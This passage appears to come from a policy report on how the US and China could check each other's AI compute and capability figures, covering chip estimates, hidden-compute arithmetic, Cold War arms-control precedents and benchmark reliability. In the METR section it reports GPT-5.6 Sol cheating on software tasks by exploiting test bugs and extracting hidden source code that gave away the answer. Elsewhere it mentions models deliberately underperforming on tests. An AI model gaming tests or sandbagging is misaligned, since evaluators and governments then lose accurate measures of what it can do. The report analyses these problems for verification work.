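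Even a careful advocate can get a figure wrong. In December 2025, after Trump approved H200 sales to China, the former National Security Council official McGuire argued in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei was no rival to Nvidia and that the controls should remain. His median case had Huawei making 400,000 chips in 2025, and he described 800,000 as very aggressive, double the highest public estimate. IDC later counted slightly more than 800,000. McGuire also gave SemiAnalysis's estimate for 2025 as 200,000 to 300,000, but the firm's September post gives 805,000 for that year and a figure close to McGuire's range for 2026. He may have used another of the firm's publications.

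He calculated that even with 800,000 chips, Huawei would produce only about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, so his main conclusion still holds. A fourfold disagreement about Huawei's output hardly affects estimates of the American lead in production, but it matters a great deal for forecasting when China could do without American chips.

### What Beijing declares

Chinese companies and ministries publish figures too. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports that Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, cited the company's own data in the autumn of 2026 when he said that Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China. Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc* notes that he gave no sales figures. The claim is plausible, since Nvidia's chief executive has said that his company's share of the Chinese market has fallen to zero. But he has a reason to stress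 the loss, because Nvidia would like that market back.

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology put nationwide "intelligent computing" capacity at 788 EFLOPS (one EFLOPS is $10^{18}$ operations a second) in June 2025, according to Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会* (2025). A year later it put the figure at 2,185 EFLOPS, according to CCTV News' *MIIT Unveils Latest Developments in Computing Power* (2026), so the declared total grew about 2.8-fold. The ministry also said that China had 52 sites with more than 10,000 AI cards each, which a rival with satellites could begin to check.

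A second official figure for June 2026 is about 10% higher. Internet Info Agency (2026) reported that Hu Jianbo, director of the National Institute of Data Development, gave a figure of 2,400 EFLOPS, up 50.9% since the end of 2025. That growth rate is consistent with the National Data Administration's figure of 1,590 EFLOPS for the end of 2025, reported in CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). Two parts of the Chinese state therefore seem to count slightly differently. Because both publish their totals, the gap more likely reflects a difference in coverage than deceit, but a suspicious reader in Washington could interpret it either way.

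The announcements don't state the precision of the arithmetic, which matters more than that 10%. Chips work faster with shorter numbers. Huawei's Ascend 950 performs $10^{15}$ operations a second with 8-bit numbers and twice as many with 4-bit numbers, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia's H100, the usual yardstick, performs about $10^{15}$ a second with 16-bit numbers and $2 \times 10^{15}$ with 8-bit numbers. The ministry's total rose by 1,397 EFLOPS in a year, which could be equivalent to 1.4 million H100s if it counts 16-bit operations or 0.7 million if it counts 8-bit operations.

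An outsider can compare this with chip shipments. IDC counted about 4 million AI cards shipped in China in 2025, including 2.2 million from Nvidia, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market*. If all of Nvidia's cards were H20s, which have about a sixth of the H200's processing power, they would equal roughly 370,000 H100s. DeepSeek's researchers measured Huawei's 910C at 60% of an H100's performance. At that rate, Huawei's 812,000 cards would add the equivalent of about 490,000 H100s. The total would be about 860,000, not counting roughly a million cards from AMD and smaller Chinese makers.

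The result falls between the two readings of the official figure, and the periods overlap by only six months. An outsider can say that the declared growth is about the right size, but can't tell whether it is somewhat too high or too low. Beijing could remove much of the doubt by stating how precise the official figure is, without revealing anything about any company or site.

### Fifty to one, or ten to one

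Estimates of the gap between the two countries vary even more, depending on what they compare. IFP puts the American advantage at 50 to 100 times in the production of AI computing power but only about 10 times in access to it. It attributes the difference to four routes by which China gets chips it didn't make: approved sales, smuggling, foreign factories that may be producing for Chinese front companies, and cloud rental. IFP wants to close these routes, and a large gap between the two ratios helps its case. It cites forthcoming work for the tenfold figure, so nobody else can check that figure yet.

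Other estimates suggest that the production ratio is reasonable, but it depends partly on whether a Huawei Ascend chip with Korean memory counts as Chinese. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce the equivalent of 880,000 H100s in 2026 and Nvidia 23 million, a ratio of about 26. If Huawei could use only Chinese-made memory, its output might stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028, a ratio of about 100.

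The two IFP ratios together imply that roughly 80% to 90% of the compute available to China comes from outside its own production, ignoring chips that go to other countries. If the American side produces 100 units and China produces one, China must get about eight of the American units for the access ratio to be ten to one, leaving 92 against nine. If the American side produces 50 units, China must get between three and four. The IDC shipments point to a smaller foreign share, unless renting and smuggling are very large or the Ascends built from foreign parts count as foreign.

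If IFP is even roughly right, American companies' sales and cloud records contain much of the evidence about China's current compute, which makes a Chinese declaration easier to check. But the access ratio can change quickly, and the export rules of 16 November 2026 could raise it towards the production ratio. A forecast that starts from "ten to one" therefore needs a date and a list of the routes it counts.

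### Declared and undeclared compute

Checking a declaration takes two separate inquiries. One asks whether the data centres on the list contain and do what the government claims, and the other asks whether any are missing from the list. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, organise their scheme around this distinction. They describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle do the whole job if fully built:

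- security features inside AI chips that log what the chips do
- network taps that record the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure physical quantities such as power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

The chip features offer the clearest view, but existing chips without secure versions of these features might need replacing, and a rival would have to trust the supplier. Engineers could fit some taps and sensors to chips already in use. The strongest taps would need new hardware next to the chips, and much of this equipment still has to be designed and tested. Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence need no new technology, but their success depends on how loyal people are and how well they lie. The document is a working paper that has not been formally peer reviewed and draws partly on 18 expert interviews.

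Several layers of checks are useful because a cheat has to get past all of them. If each layer had an even chance of catching a hidden data centre and their failures were unrelated, three layers would miss it one time in eight and six would miss it one time in 64. But the failures would be somewhat related, because workers who will not inform on their employer probably will not reveal the data centre in interviews either.

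Baker and colleagues had binding rules in mind, such as a requirement to test a model before release. To enforce such a rule, inspectors must know which model, data and code a developer used. A forecast needs only the number and type of chips, their location, and roughly how much of their time goes to training. Sensors might be able to measure training time, because training and ordinary use produce different patterns in a data centre's power consumption. IFP calls it an open question whether this would work if an operator tried to disguise those patterns.

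Finding undeclared sites falls mainly to intelligence agencies, and IFP recommends that American agencies track foreign compute much as they track nuclear weapons material. IFP also says that barely 50 people in the world work on the technical side of AI verification, even by optimistic counts. So for the next few years, a shared forecast would probably have to rely on declarations, sales records and each side's own intelligence, perhaps with a few agreed site visits.

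### How much hidden compute would matter

Whether that is good enough depends on how far a hidden stock would throw off the forecast. Suppose a country has compute $C$, growing $g$-fold a year, and hides a share $h$ of it. It will reach some threshold $T$ after $\ln(T/C)/\ln g$ years. Its rival sees only $(1-h)C$ and expects this to take $\ln\left(T/((1-h)C)\right)/\ln g$ years. The rival's forecast is therefore late by

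$$\Delta t = \frac{\ln\left(\frac{1}{1-h}\right)}{\ln g}$$

years. The threshold cancels out, so the error is the same for a near milestone as for a distant one. The table gives the delay for China's declared growth rate and for a fivefold rate, which is a little above the 4.2-fold annual growth that McGuire cites for the compute used in the largest training runs.

| Share hidden | Growth of 2.8 times a year | Growth of 5 times a year |
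|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 weeks | 3.5 weeks |
| 25% | 3.4 months | 2.1 months |
| 50% | 8.1 months | 5.2 months |
| 75% | 16 months | 10 months |

Errors in counting compute change the forecast surprisingly little. If two governments could accept a forecast that was off by three months, then with compute growing fivefold a year, their inspectors could miss a third of it. Baker and colleagues limit their scheme to operations that use thousands of chips for several months. A single operation below that size would use well under 1% of a stock of two million chips, and missing it would shift the forecast by a couple of days.

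Concealment causes larger timing errors when output grows slowly. If IDC's count was right, the 200,000 figure for Huawei's 2025 output missed three-quarters of the total. Epoch AI expects that output to grow about 1.9-fold in 2026. At that rate, a forecast based on the lower figure would put the date Huawei reaches a given volume more than two years too late.

The formula also assumes that the hidden share stays constant. If that share rose from 10% to 50% over two years while total compute grew fivefold a year, the rival would measure growth of 3.7-fold a year. Its forecast would have the wrong starting point and growth rate, and would fall further behind each year.

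A country's total compute is a poor guide to the size of its largest project. Suppose the largest declared training run uses 5% of the country's compute, while a secret project uses all of a hidden 10%. The secret run could be twice as large as the declared one. At fivefold annual growth, that is a lead of about five months, compared with three and a half weeks when the hidden 10% is measured against the national total. A check accurate enough for forecasting the national total could therefore be far too loose for forecasting the largest run.

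### What a chip count leaves out

All of these dates leave out better training methods and treat capability as if it depended on compute alone. IFP says that the efficiency of training compute may be improving at least tenfold a year. If efficiency grows $a$-fold a year, then effective compute (the amount that would have been needed with today's methods) grows by $g \times a$, and the delay becomes

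$$\Delta t = \frac{\ln\left(\frac{1}{1-h}\right)}{\ln(g \times a)}$$

If compute grows fivefold a year ($g = 5$) and efficiency improves tenfold a year ($a = 10$), hiding half the compute shifts the date by only about two months, compared with five if efficiency doesn't improve. This is consistent with IFP's estimate that a tenfold compute advantage gives the United States a lead of about eight months. If compute grows 4.2-fold a year, a tenfold advantage would give a lead of 19 months with no change in efficiency, but a little over seven with tenfold efficiency gains each year. The match could be a coincidence, since China also narrows the gap by training models on the outputs of American ones.

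Faster efficiency gains make hidden chips less important, but they also make the forecast depend more on the rate of those gains, which inspectors cannot measure by counting chips. Suppose two governments want to know when developers will have a thousand times today's effective compute, and they agree that compute is growing fivefold a year. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, it will take about 21 months. If efficiency improves threefold a year, it will take nearly 31 months. The gap of more than nine months is almost twice the error from hiding half of all chips when compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency stays constant, and it can arise even if both governments have completely honest data.

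A company can keep a new method secret, and a method that doubles efficiency has the same effect as doubling the number of chips. Secret methods don't affect forecasts of chip numbers or the size of training runs, so compute checks are most valuable for those forecasts. Forecasts of what models will be able to do also need evidence from the models.

### Soldiers and missile silos

Cold War negotiators twice tried to agree on a starting number, with opposite results. In October 1973, NATO and the Warsaw Pact opened the Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions (MBFR) talks in Vienna to cut troop numbers in central Europe. In 1976 the Pact declared that it had 805,000 ground troops in the area. NATO estimated from its intelligence that the Pact had about 960,000, while NATO itself had about 790,000.

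Both alliances came to accept, in principle, an equal ceiling of 700,000 soldiers. By NATO's figures, the Pact would have had to remove about 260,000 and NATO about 90,000, but by the Pact's own figures it would have had to remove only 105,000. The dispute over data was therefore also a dispute over how many soldiers the Pact would have to remove, and the Pact could not accept NATO's figure without admitting that its own declaration was false.

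Neither side could prove its case, because soldiers move around and the two alliances had not agreed on which people in uniform to count. For example, some did jobs that civilians did in the West. In December 1985 NATO offered to set the argument aside and begin with small withdrawals and inspections, but the talks ended in February 1989 without a treaty.

The second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty (SALT II), which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in June 1979, came with a memorandum of agreed data. It listed 2,283 missile launchers and heavy bombers for the United States and 2,504 for the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union was declaring about 250 more than the treaty's final ceiling of 2,250. But American satellites could count silos, submarines and bombers, so a false number would have gained Moscow little.

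The data base mainly showed that both governments were applying the same counting rules. Under one rule, if a type of missile had been tested with several warheads that could strike separate targets, every missile of that type counted as carrying them, regardless of its actual load. At two Soviet missile fields, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, silos for different missiles looked too much alike, so the treaty counted them all in the more heavily armed category. The US Senate never approved the treaty, for reasons that had little to do with these figures.

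The comparison with AI can only be inferred, but large data centres, like missile silos, are easier to count than the chips inside them, which are more like soldiers. A SALT-style rule would count every chip of a given model at its full rated speed, however its owner used it. Where nobody could inspect the chips, the rule might assume that a building held as many as its power supply could run. This would overstate the stock of computing power but give states less to argue about.

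The governments would still have to agree on a unit. According to specifications from Epoch AI, Nvidia's B300 is 6.75 times as fast as the Ascend 950DT at 4-bit arithmetic but has only twice its memory bandwidth. Engineers from the two countries could test both chips together, as American and Soviet scientists jointly measured nuclear tests in 1988. The results would settle how fast each chip is on each measure, but not which measure the governments should use.

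A forecast should be easier to agree on than an MBFR ceiling, because neither side has to give up chips when the number changes. This advantage would disappear if either government expected the forecast to become the baseline for a later limit, since it would then bargain over the starting figure as the Warsaw Pact did. Agreeing on the unit and the counting rules before either side presents a total would help, because neither would yet know exactly which definition suits it best.

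## Checking the capability measurements

Two laboratories can give the same AI model the same test and get scores that differ by tens of percentage points, even if neither makes a mistake. A score depends on the software and tools around the model, how hard the testers try to draw out its ability, how they mark the answers, and whether the questions are sound. Laboratories that time the same chip on the same arithmetic should get nearly the same speed. A forecast of AI capabilities therefore starts from a weaker measurement than a forecast of chип performance, and a suspicious government has more grounds for rejecting it.

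### The software around the model

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which a model must work out the rules and the goal by playing, without instructions. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, published two scores together for OpenAI's newest model on the same games, 62.7% and 99.9% (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

Most of the difference came from the harness, the software that shows the model each game and passes on its moves. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. Even with its reasoning setting at "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter harness, well above its best result with the Standard harness. With the Standard harness, it scored 35.2% on "none", 17.5%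 on "low" and 62.7% on "max", so a higher setting didn't always help.

OpenAI had complained about the harness two months earlier. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official software discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra later supported this result, and ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score.

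ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare developers' models under the same conditions. A government that wants to know what a rival's AI can do in practice should care more about the other score, because the rival will use whatever features the developer has built. The two scores are easy to mix up. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. That comparison implied a gain of 92 points, but the gain on the Standard harness alone was 55.

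If two governments had forecast in July, without naming a harness, that no model would pass 90% on ARC-AGI-3 before 2027, by September they could both have cited ARC Prize, one to declare the forecast wrong and the other to call it still open. A forecast about reaching "human level" would have been no clearer. ARC Prize says that humans can solve every game, but scores also depend on how few moves a player needs, and OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public set.

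A few lines of instructions can change a model's test scores. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main AI testing body, gave mathematics tests to GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai. CAISI used the company's own short prompt, which told the model how to set out its explanation, answer and confidence. Without the prompt, scores were 5–10% lower, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). A less careful tester could have left out the prompt and reported the lower scores in good faith.

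### How to mark a cheat

The scoring rule can matter even more than the harness. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on its set of software tasks. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

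| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks |

A skilled person works about 160 hours in a month, so the lowest estimate from the same runs puts the model at about a day and a half of work, and the highest at well over a month. A forecast that models will reach month-long tasks by 2028 could look cautious or already out of date, depending on which estimate is used. If horizons double every four months, the gap between the two is about a year and a half of progress.

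There are arguments for more than one way to score cheating. Counting it as failure makes sense if the forecast is about useful work, because a model that cheats hasn't completed the task. But a government worried about cyberattacks may consider a model more capable if it can break into its own test. Leaving out the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

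METR considers none of the three measurements robust. It based its conclusion that the model was not far beyond its competitors partly on the long-term trend and partly on other test scores OpenAI had shared. METR counted only the cheating it detected. Two rival governments could agree before a test on a rule for handling cheating, but they would also need to agree on who decides whether an attempt was cheating.

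### Errors in the test

FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems with definite answers, which should leave little room for dispute over marking. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* disclosed that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, the final share with errors was 42%.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 deleted ones out of an original 350. In Tier 4, the hardest group, Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 problems and deleted 7. The deletions alone would raise a model's score from 50% to 58% if it had solved 25 of the 50 problems but none of the seven deleted ones. An analyst who didn't know about the revision might mistake that jump for a breakthrough.

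Digital Applied, a marketing agency, reports in *FrontierMath v2* (2026) that the corrections raised scores across the board but left the rankings broadly unchanged. If that is right, a faulty test can still support a claim about which country's model is ahead, since the errors lowered all models' scores in roughly the same way. It is much less useful for forecasting when a model will reach 90%.

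Epoch also sets a hard limit of one million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per problem. Forecasters who named this test would have to specify whether a model in 2028 gets the same allowance. Beijing might object to the test itself, because OpenAI paid for FrontierMath's development and has exclusive access to part of it.

### What Washington finds when it tests Chinese models

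Even a sound test with an agreed harness can mislead if a developer trains its model on the questions, which is known as contamination. A model may also perform below its real ability, accidentally or deliberately, so a low score is weaker evidence of inability than a high score obtained without cheating is of ability. A developer may also keep its best model out of the test.

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro shows how hard it can be to tell contamination from other causes. By the Chinese developer's own results, the model was about as capable as American models that were two months old. CAISI (2026) put it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had chosen its tests in advance, and two of them used questions that the public couldn't see. Some of the results, in percent, were:

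| Test | Questions | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Public | 90 | 96 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | Public | 97 | 100 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (programming) | Public | 74 | 81 |
| PortBench (programming) | Held by CAISI | 44 | 78 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Mostly held back | 46 | 79 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Public | 32 (estimated from a subset) | 71 |

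The gap between the models grows from 7 points on the public programming test to 34 on the secret one, which fits the suspicion that DeepSeek's model had seen public questions in training. But the gap is just as wide on the hacking test, which is public. The science and mathematics tests also leave little room for a gap, because even the weaker model gets nearly everything right. DeepSeek may have chosen to publish the results that made its model look good, without training on any test.

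To combine the results, CAISI used a simple version of item response theory, which psychologists developed for comparing students who sit exams. Each model $i$ has an ability $\theta_i$ and each task $j$ a difficulty $\delta_j$, and the chance of success is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\delta_j)}}$$

The method estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. On the scale that CAISI publishes, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, each give or take 28, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. If DeepSeek V4 Pro solved a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would be expected to solve it about 93% of the time.

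Those narrow margins account for statistical noise but not for the choice of subjects. CAISI gave equal weight to hacking, programming, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. A Chinese evaluator who left out hacking and abstract reasoning would probably find a smaller gap, and could defend the choice. The gap had also varied by subject in CAISI's earlier evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Moonshot AI model from November 2025. Kimi scored 93.1% to GPT-5's 91.8% on one mathematics test, but 40.0% to GPT-5's 73.5% on a hacking test.

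When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) jointly tested its hacking ability. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) reported that the model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models did so in six and seven. With so few attempts, Kimi K3's true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The institutes called the results preliminary and said the way the model was hosted limited which tests they could run.

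One independent critic objected that Kimi K3 uses unusually many tokens and had probably hit the limit of 100 million per attempt before showing its full ability. The objection is plausible, but settling it would require a rerun with a higher limit. The setup also favoured the American models because the institutes switched off those models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability. But Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks, so the difference in safeguards probably explains little of the gap.

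The findings soon became part of a political argument. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that they supported an accusation by Trump's science adviser, Kratsios, that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on the outputs of an Anthropic model. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on those outputs would have few such answers to learn from. This would explain why Kimi K3 is strong in general but weak at hacking, but Moonshot may instead have put less work into training it for hacking tasks.

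Detailed official Chinese replies to CAISI's methods are hard to find, and the clearest evidence of disagreement is in the scores that developers report themselves. For example, Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, while CAISI measured it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Beijing can easily dismiss CAISI as a participant in the AI competition. NIST, its parent agency, says that CAISI's tasks include assessing "adversary AI systems" and describes it as part of an effort to advance American leadership in AI. In its report on Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI also scored how often the model repeated Communist Party talking points, which is unlikely to have made Beijing more receptive to the report's mathematics results.

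Yet CAISI has reported a smaller American lead than Washington might like. In the spring, it estimated a lead of eight months, shorter than the year or more that Trump claimed in September. In July, it judged GLM-5.2, released in June, about equal to an American model six months older. This makes its estimates somewhat more credible, although a short lead also suits advocates of tighter export controls.

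Beijing could check only part of this work. DeepSeek and Z.ai publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so CAISI could run the models on servers it controlled and reproduce some of the developers' own scores. A Chinese laboratory could do the same for the Chinese models. But it has no access to the American models with their safeguards off, or to the questions in PortBench, so it would have to trust the American half of the comparison.

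### Testing together

Friendly governments have begun to compare their testing methods. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science connects government AI bodies from ten members, including the United States, Britain, the European Union and Singapore, but not China. It has run three joint testing exercises. The first took place in November 2024. The network presented the second, which compared tests across languages, in Paris under its earlier name (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025). The results of the third came out in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025).

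The third exercise dealt with AI agents, which plan and use tools to complete tasks. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* doesn't list the United States among the participants. In the cybersecurity half, testers from Britain, Australia and the EU ran two openly available models on two sets of hacking tasks. They all started with the same limits, ten attempts per task and at most 2.5 million tokens per attempt, to make sure their setups were consistent. Each institute then varied settings such as the number of attempts, the wording of the prompt and the randomness of the model's output.

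Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes, and removing a single tool made little difference. More randomness hurt one model's performance but hardly affected the other's, so a setting that looks neutral could favour one side. The testers also found that the models had run into software faults in the test environment on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. A stronger model could probably have worked around the faults, but an institute that looked only at the final score would have attributed all of these failures to the model.

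The other half of the exercise covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages, including Mandarin. The institutes used two AI models to judge how safely the agents had behaved, then had people check the judgements. One model's judgements differed from the human reviewers' about 23% of the time, and the other's about 28%. In most languages, the models were more lenient than the reviewers. If Washington and Beijing used an AI model to judge the tests, they would have to choose one that neither side had built to favour itself, and still check a sample by hand.

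The exercise shows that institutes in several countries can run a common test and find its faults, but not that rivals could. The participants had little reason to cheat. They kept the models anonymous and, according to UK AISI, cared more about methods than scores. The United States and China could start with a similarly modest test, in which both run the same openly available model on the same tasks, under the same settings, and check whether their scores match. Neither would have to reveal anything about its best systems.

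They could also borrow a distinction from the network's best-practice guide, which advises evaluators to mark every model by the same rules but allows prompts and settings to differ when the aim is to find out the most each model can do (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026). However, the guide doesn't cover agents in detail, and forecasts about month-long tasks depend on tests of agents. National interests also enter the network's discussions, which NIST (2026) says CAISI will use to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for sound measurement.

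### What each safeguard covers

A US-Chinese test could combine several safeguards, each aimed at a different weakness:

| Safeguard | What it protects against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks written jointly and kept secret | Training on the test, and questions chosen by one side | Each side knows the tasks it wrote |
| Each side runs the other's tests | Invented scores and faulty setups | Testers need the weights or equally full access |
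| Witnessed runs | Changed settings and discarded bad results | Witnesses can't see what went into training |
| A third-party laboratory | Biased testing and marking | The developer controls access |
| Agreed harness and budget | Gaps that come only from the setup | The setup may suit one model better, and will age |

Jointly written tasks can also help measure contamination. Suppose each government writes half the tasks and both countries' models attempt all of them. The American model gets 80% on the American half and 60% on the Chinese half, while the Chinese model gets 55% and 75%. The American model leads by 25 points on the American half, and the Chinese model leads by 15 on the Chinese half. If home advantage is the same for both, it is the average of those leads, 20 points, and the American model's real lead is 5 points.

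That calculation doesn't show whether the home advantage came from leaked questions or from differences in language and subject. It also fails if one side leaks its tasks to its developers and the other doesn't. The tasks wouldn't stay secret either, because a company that runs a closed model on its own servers can see each question that testers send. The governments would need new tasks for each round and a way to show that they were as hard as the old ones.

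A third-party laboratory's independence depends on its contract. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published. METR says the review was meant to protect confidential information and didn't change its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A laboratory serving two rival governments would need the right to give both the same findings without the developer's permission.

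### Models that nobody submits

None of these safeguards can detect a model that its developer never submits. Witnesses who watch an entire test can confirm that its result is accurate, but not that the developer has no better model elsewhere. Testing by a neutral laboratory would not reveal such a model either, nor would improving the questions or the harness.

Only the search for undeclared computing, which Baker and colleagues treat as a separate task, could point to a withheld model. If inspectors found a large training run that no declared model accounted for, they would have grounds to ask what it had produced, but they still wouldn't know how capable that model was. A developer could also improve a declared model after the test, which would be harder to notice because it can take far less computing power than the original training.

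Counting unreleased models can change an estimate of who is ahead. CAISI compared publicly released models when it estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind. If American companies' best internal models were six months ahead of their public ones, and Chinese companies' were two months ahead, the real gap would be 12 months. If those leads were reversed, it would be four. A shared forecast could avoid part of this problem by predicting only what released models will do, but a government that fears a secret military system would find it much less useful.

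Information about how AI companies work might give some warning that they are using better models than they have released. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures of how far AI has automated AI research, since test scores may not show how much a model speeds up real work. The measures include how researchers spend their time, how companies divide their computing power and what share of their research spending goes on capital. If a company's research sped up while its staff shrank, it might be using such a model, although better organisation could also explain the change.

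Chan and colleagues suggest that companies might report some of these measures confidentially to their own governments, perhaps as industry-wide totals. Sharing them with a rival state would be a much bigger step. Totals would reveal less than figures for each company, but they could also hide the one laboratory whose unreleased model mattered most.

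## How much can be shown without giving secrets away

Chip counts, site visits and witnessed tests persuade a rival by revealing information, some of which could help it in a conflict. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this risk is the main reason states so seldom agree to limit their weapons.

### The transparency-security trade-off

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state might secretly build weapons while another watches it and can respond by arming, imposing sanctions or attacking. A deal has to give the watcher a good enough chance of catching a cheat (the transparency requirement). But the watcher must not learn so much from its access that it would do better to break the deal and exploit that knowledge (the security requirement).

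Let $\lambda$ be the chance that one period of secret work succeeds, $k$ the cost of that work, and $G$ what the cheat gains from success compared with being punished. Let $S$ be the value that the deal creates and $\tau$ the chance that the watcher notices an attempt. If we ignore the lower value of later payoffs, the watched state can be induced to keep its word when

$$[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \ge \lambda G - k$$

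The right-hand side is the value of a period of cheating. The left-hand side is the cheat's expected loss from ending the deal, which happens if the weapon is finished or the watcher notices the cheating. With $\lambda = 0.1$, $k = 0.1$, $S = 1$ and $G = 5$, the watcher needs at least a one-in-three chance of detection to deter cheating. If the weapon is worth 8 instead of 5, the watcher needs at least a two-in-three chance.

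The security requirement puts a ceiling on $\tau$, because closer inspection also increases what the watcher could gain by attacking. If the ceiling in this example were one in two, the states could make a deal about the less valuable weapon but not about the more valuable one. If inspections revealed only compliance, there would be no ceiling, and Coe and Vaynman prove that a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. Making inspections reveal fewer secrets can therefore help more than sending extra inspectors.

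Iraq is their clearest case. By 1996 it had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, but it kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. American intelligence kept concluding that the programmes continued, largely because Iraq had hidden things successfully in the past and was presumed to be doing so again. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France wanted them to be sure that Germany was complying. The powers did manage to limit large warships, which spies could count without inspections.

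The trade-off between openness and secrecy is worse for weapons that are small, quick to make or similar to civilian goods, because inspectors have to look more closely. It is also worse when other secrets are kept near whatever they are inspecting. Both problems apply to AI. The same chips can train a chatbot or a military system, and a data centre may run commercial and intelligence work in neighbouring halls.

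A forecast can need less thorough inspection than a treaty because it limits nobody. The rival doesn't have to catch cheats and only needs data good enough for the accuracy it wants. For a projection of national compute, inspectors can miss a good many chips. But a spy on the inspection team learns just as much from a visit for a forecast as from a visit for a treaty.

### What each kind of AI data gives away

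| Data | Use in a forecast | What a rival could do with it | A less revealing substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total compute | Starting point for any projection | See whether its export controls work | A range, or proof that the total is below a limit |
| Site locations | Let inspectors check the total | Plan sabotage or strikes | Visits to a few sites picked at random |
| Training methods | Explain gains in efficiency | Copy them | The yearly rate of improvement |
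| Model weights | Very little | Run the model and remove its safeguards | Scores from a trusted test |
| Unreleased test results | Best evidence about the next models | Learn how far ahead or behind it is | Broad score bands, or results sealed until release |

China already publishes a national compute total, so the total itself can't be very sensitive, but a breakdown by source would be. If Beijing declared how much of its compute came from smuggled chips and how much from rented foreign data centres, Washington would know which route to close first. Coe and Vaynman include sanctions among the ways a monitoring state might respond, and they warn that even voluntary reports can let others infer things the reporting state didn't mean to reveal. Unfortunately, the total would be easiest to check with that breakdown.

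Rival states will find most large data centres by satellite, so hiding their addresses protects little. An inspector who walks through one learns much more, including how power and cooling reach the chips and which cables a saboteur would need to cut.

Training methods are the hardest thing to show without giving secrets away. Efficiency gains can affect a capability forecast more than hidden chips do, so a rival has good reason to ask about them, but explaining a method gives it away. A government could say only that its developers now need a fifth of the compute they needed a year ago to reach the same score. This would not reveal the method, but the rival could verify the claim only by rerunning both the old training and the new.

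Forecasters do not need a copy of a model's weights if the scores are trustworthy. Several leading Chinese developers publish their weights while the main American ones keep theirs secret, so a rule of equal disclosure would require the American side to give up much more.

Unreleased test results are useful because they are secret. A score from a model six months before its release is probably a better guide to the following year than any trend line, but a rival can also use it to see whether it is losing. That information is much less valuable once the model is public, so waiting until then to share the score avoids some of the harm.

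### Seismologists and their two levels of data

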